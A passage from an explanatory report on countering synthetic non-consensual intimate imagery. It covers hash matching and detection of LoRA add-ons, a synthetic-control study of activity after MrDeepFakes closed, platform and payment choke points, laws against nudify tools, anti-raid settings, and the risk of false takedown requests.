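Hash matching also tends to miss newly generated pictures, even of the same woman in the same scene, because each starts from different random static. Two unrelated 64-bit fingerprints differ in about 32 positions on average. If a platform accepts up to 8 differences as a match, and the bits behave like coin tosses, the chance of an accidental match is about 3 in 10 billion. The platform will therefore very rarely flag an innocent picture by mistake, but it will probably miss a new fake too.

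Matching should work better on fakes from a nudify tool that changes only the clothes. Suppose two fakes come from the same photo, and the altered area covers 16 of the 64 squares in the fingerprint. If half of those squares differ between the two fakes, the fingerprints differ in 8 positions and still match. But the target's original clothed photo might match just as well, so the platform could block that too.

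If a harasser has a LoRA of the target, removing the add-on file may do more good than removing the pictures he makes with it. According to Mai and colleagues, platforms have no equivalent of hash matching for finding these files. Checking a suspicious file by generating pictures and comparing them with the target's face would create new abusive images of her. For child abuse material, researchers have developed a safer test. They feed random noise through a model with the add-on attached, record the model's internal activity, and train a program to separate abusive files from harmless ones. This test detects a type of content, not a particular woman's likeness.

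### When the largest deepfake site closed

Removing a whole site should disrupt abuse more than removing one picture, unless its users move elsewhere. MrDeepFakes announced its closure within a week of 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the two events as one shock and measured activity on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

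The researchers could not simply compare the sites before and after, because activity might have changed anyway. They used a method called synthetic control, which predicts what would have happened without the shock from groups that it should not have affected. Here, those groups were sections for other kinds of pornography on the same site. The prediction for week t is

predicted posts(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

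where each x is the number of posts in one comparison section. The weights w cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A program chooses them so that the prediction follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock.

Suppose the deepfake section had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before the shock. One comparison section had 80, 90 and 100, and another had 120, 130 and 140. Giving each comparison section a weight of one half reproduces the deepfake section's counts exactly. If the comparison sections have 110 and 150 posts after the shock, the prediction for the deepfake section is 130. If it actually has 190, the gap is 60 posts.

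To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the shock had affected that section instead. They compared the size of the prediction errors before and after the shock. If the deepfake section has the largest increase in error among 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
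|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | Posts in the deepfake section | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A | Newly active contributors there | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B | Newly active contributors with that tag | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B | Posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan | Posts on the adult requests board | +3,294 | 0.100 |

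The gaps are large on Website A, whose deepfake section had roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study, and on the 4chan board, which had roughly 10,000. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic NCII. Most seemed to concern private individuals. The researchers conclude that the shock moved activity between sites rather than suppressing it.

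The researchers have good evidence that activity did not fall on these sites, but weaker evidence about what caused the rise. Activity on Website A began to rise above the prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers reran the analysis from 16 March, a British deadline for sites to assess their risks, and found a similar gap. They suggest that users may have been anticipating new laws, though it is not obvious why that would make people post more.

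Better tools are at least as good an explanation for the pattern. New image and video models made fakes easier to produce during 2025 but had no comparable effect on most of the comparison sections. Synthetic control cannot separate the effect of such a change from that of a law if both affect the same section at about the same time.

The number of posts also casts doubt on simple displacement. MrDeepFakes averaged fewer than 200 weekly posts with pictures or videos over its lifetime, while the gap on Website A alone was 737. Unless the people who moved became far more active, most of the extra posts must have come from elsewhere. The researchers did not follow individual users between sites.

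The results for the other two sites also need caution. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag can include pictures of invented women. The "Fakes" tag, which is specifically for altering someone to look like another person, showed no clear change. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the rise there overlaps with the site's recovery. Comparison with other 4chan boards partly corrects for this, because they were down too. With only ten boards in the comparison, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, which the researchers treat as significant although the usual threshold is 0.05.

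The study ended almost eight months before the removal duty began, so it cannot show whether the duty works. Even now, the duty may have little effect on Website A, which appeared to ignore removal requests of every kind. On 4chan, posts often disappear before anyone could process a removal request.

### Companies that abusers depend on

Nudify services and deepfake sites rely on other businesses. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, map 11 kinds of technology that support synthetic NCII, including advertising platforms, search engines, app stores, payment processors and hosting services. Any of these could cut off a site without its cooperation. The map shows where these companies could act, but not which action would prevent the most abuse.

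Hosting is probably the strongest of these choke points. MrDeepFakes blamed its closure on a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. But the site had opened a week after Reddit banned an earlier deepfake forum in 2018. Model-sharing sites are also important hosts. The models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues found, mostly on Civitai, had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total.

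Cutting off payments can hurt a nudify site that charges by the image, but not the unpaid producers on 4chan. Some businesses also find other ways to collect money, as Civitai did when it turned to cryptocurrency after its card processor withdrew. Action by payment companies can also affect lawful material. After Collective Shout's campaign pressured these companies, itch.io hid every adult game in its shop, including lawful ones.

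Advertising platforms, app stores and search engines mainly control whether casual users find a tool. Nudify sites attract more than 40 million unique visitors a month, according to research cited by Mai and colleagues. Many of those visitors probably would not look for a hidden forum. App stores have trouble deciding what to ban because ordinary editing apps may also be able to undress people in images. In another study they cite, researchers tried to put a face on a nude body using 155 face-swap services, and 70% allowed it.

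Google also accepts requests to remove sexual fakes of a target from its search results. This hides them from people who look up the target's name, but doesn't stop a harasser from sending the picture straight to her employer. The request form may be hard to find, because advertisements for paid removal services sometimes appear above it in search results, according to Indicator.

### Laws against the tools

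Some governments have gone further and banned the tools themselves. England and Wales already punish people who create or share intimate images without consent. A 2026 law also makes it an offence to create or supply a generator intended for making such images. Prosecutors must prove that intention, which could be difficult if police find a general-purpose model on a laptop but no prompts or pictures. Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions when they wrote in November 2026.

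Minnesota bans anyone who controls a site or program from letting users nudify an identifiable person, whatever the service was built for. The law exempts tools that need substantial artistic or technical skill, which protects conventional photo editors. It can still reach a general chatbot such as Grok, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but argues that the ban is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

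The EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026. It is too early to know how regulators will enforce the ban or whether users will move to services outside the EU. Like the other bans, it could make tools harder to find and sell, but it cannot remove models already on people's own computers.

### Slowing down the crowd

Platforms can also limit how many people reach the target, regardless of what those people post. This would help against new fakes that hash matching misses and against ordinary photos with cruel captions. Since 2021, Instagram has offered a setting that hides comments and messages from people who do not follow an account or only recently followed it. Twitch lets streamers restrict chat to accounts that have a verified phone number or have existed for a minimum time.

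Such limits would have hindered the man who returned to harass Roper from 22 accounts. They would have done less against the many threats she received from established accounts with real names. They can also cut a target off from her supporters, as happened when Collective Shout closed its contact forms. No public experiment appears to have measured how much abuse these settings prevent.

A platform could switch them on automatically when it detects a raid. Only 35% of the videos flagged by the programs that Mariconti and colleagues tested had actually been raided, even in the easier version of the task. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if the platform responded by banning accounts. If it only delayed replies from strangers for a day, most people affected by a false alarm would lose very little, although critics of a politician might reasonably object to being delayed during a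 scandal.

Permanent bans suit repeat offenders better. In the sample of Grok conversations, banning users after their first confirmed case could have prevented up to 45% of the abuse, provided they did not return under new names.

Bulk reporting would reduce the work for targets. Collective Shout gave up after filing 55 complaints with Australia's regulator, each with its own set of evidence. At the time of the 2024 audit, X's form already allowed several links in one report, and its staff or software apparently also grouped related copyright complaints. Reporting a whole campaign at once could also let targets explain why a picture of somebody's front door is a threat. In the Telegram study, publishers who preferred detailed reports had more posts removed than those who sent only links, but this is weak evidence that context helps because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

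Targets can also have someone else report the images. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, run by SWGfL, reported over 20,800 intimate images in 2025 and got more than 94% of them removed (SWGfL, *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*). That is far better than the audit's 0%, although the helpline deals with many platforms and mostly handles other kinds of case. This suggests that platforms can remove these pictures when they trust the person asking. The helpline also spares targets from looking through the pictures themselves. Qiwei Li, lead author of the X audit, warned in May that the American law still leaves survivors to find the pictures, report them and start again when they reappear (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

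### False reports and wrongful removals

Harassers can also use a fast removal process. Someone who wants to silence a woman could claim to be the person in her swimwear photos and demand that a platform take them down. A group could make similar demands about posts in which she documents the abuse she receives. X has already locked Roper's account for posting examples of what harassers sent her.

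Platforms have a financial reason to act on false reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the American law encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never", because it combines a short deadline and large fines with immunity for removing lawful content in good faith. She fears that people will use the law against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. She also expects enforcement to be more lenient for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

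How strong this incentive is depends on enforcement. Suppose a platform believes a report has a probability q of being valid, and that wrongly deleting a post costs it $50 in complaints and lost goodwill. If e is the chance of a fine for ignoring a valid report, deletion is cheaper whenever

q × e × $53,088 > (1 − q) × $50

If every failure led to a fine, the platform would save money by deleting a post whenever the chance of a valid report exceeded about 0.1%. If only one failure in a thousand led to a fine, the threshold would be about 48%. The $50 figure is invented, but the comparison shows why the FTC's caution so far may have limited both wrongful removals and the law's benefit to targets.

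Asking for proof of identity would stop some false reports, but real targets, such as a frightened teenager or a woman who distrusts the platform, may not want to upload a passport. Proof of identity also does not establish whether a synthetic picture shows the person reporting it. Mai and colleagues note that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated image must resemble a person, and automated face comparison does not always agree with human judgement.

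Better records would at least show how serious the problem is. Techdirt (2026) called on platforms to include removals under the Act in their transparency reports, so that the public could learn whether warnings about abuse of the law were right. The figures would need to cover rejected requests, successful appeals and the time each removal took, because a total count of deletions would not show whether a platform was helping targets or deleting whatever a mob reported.
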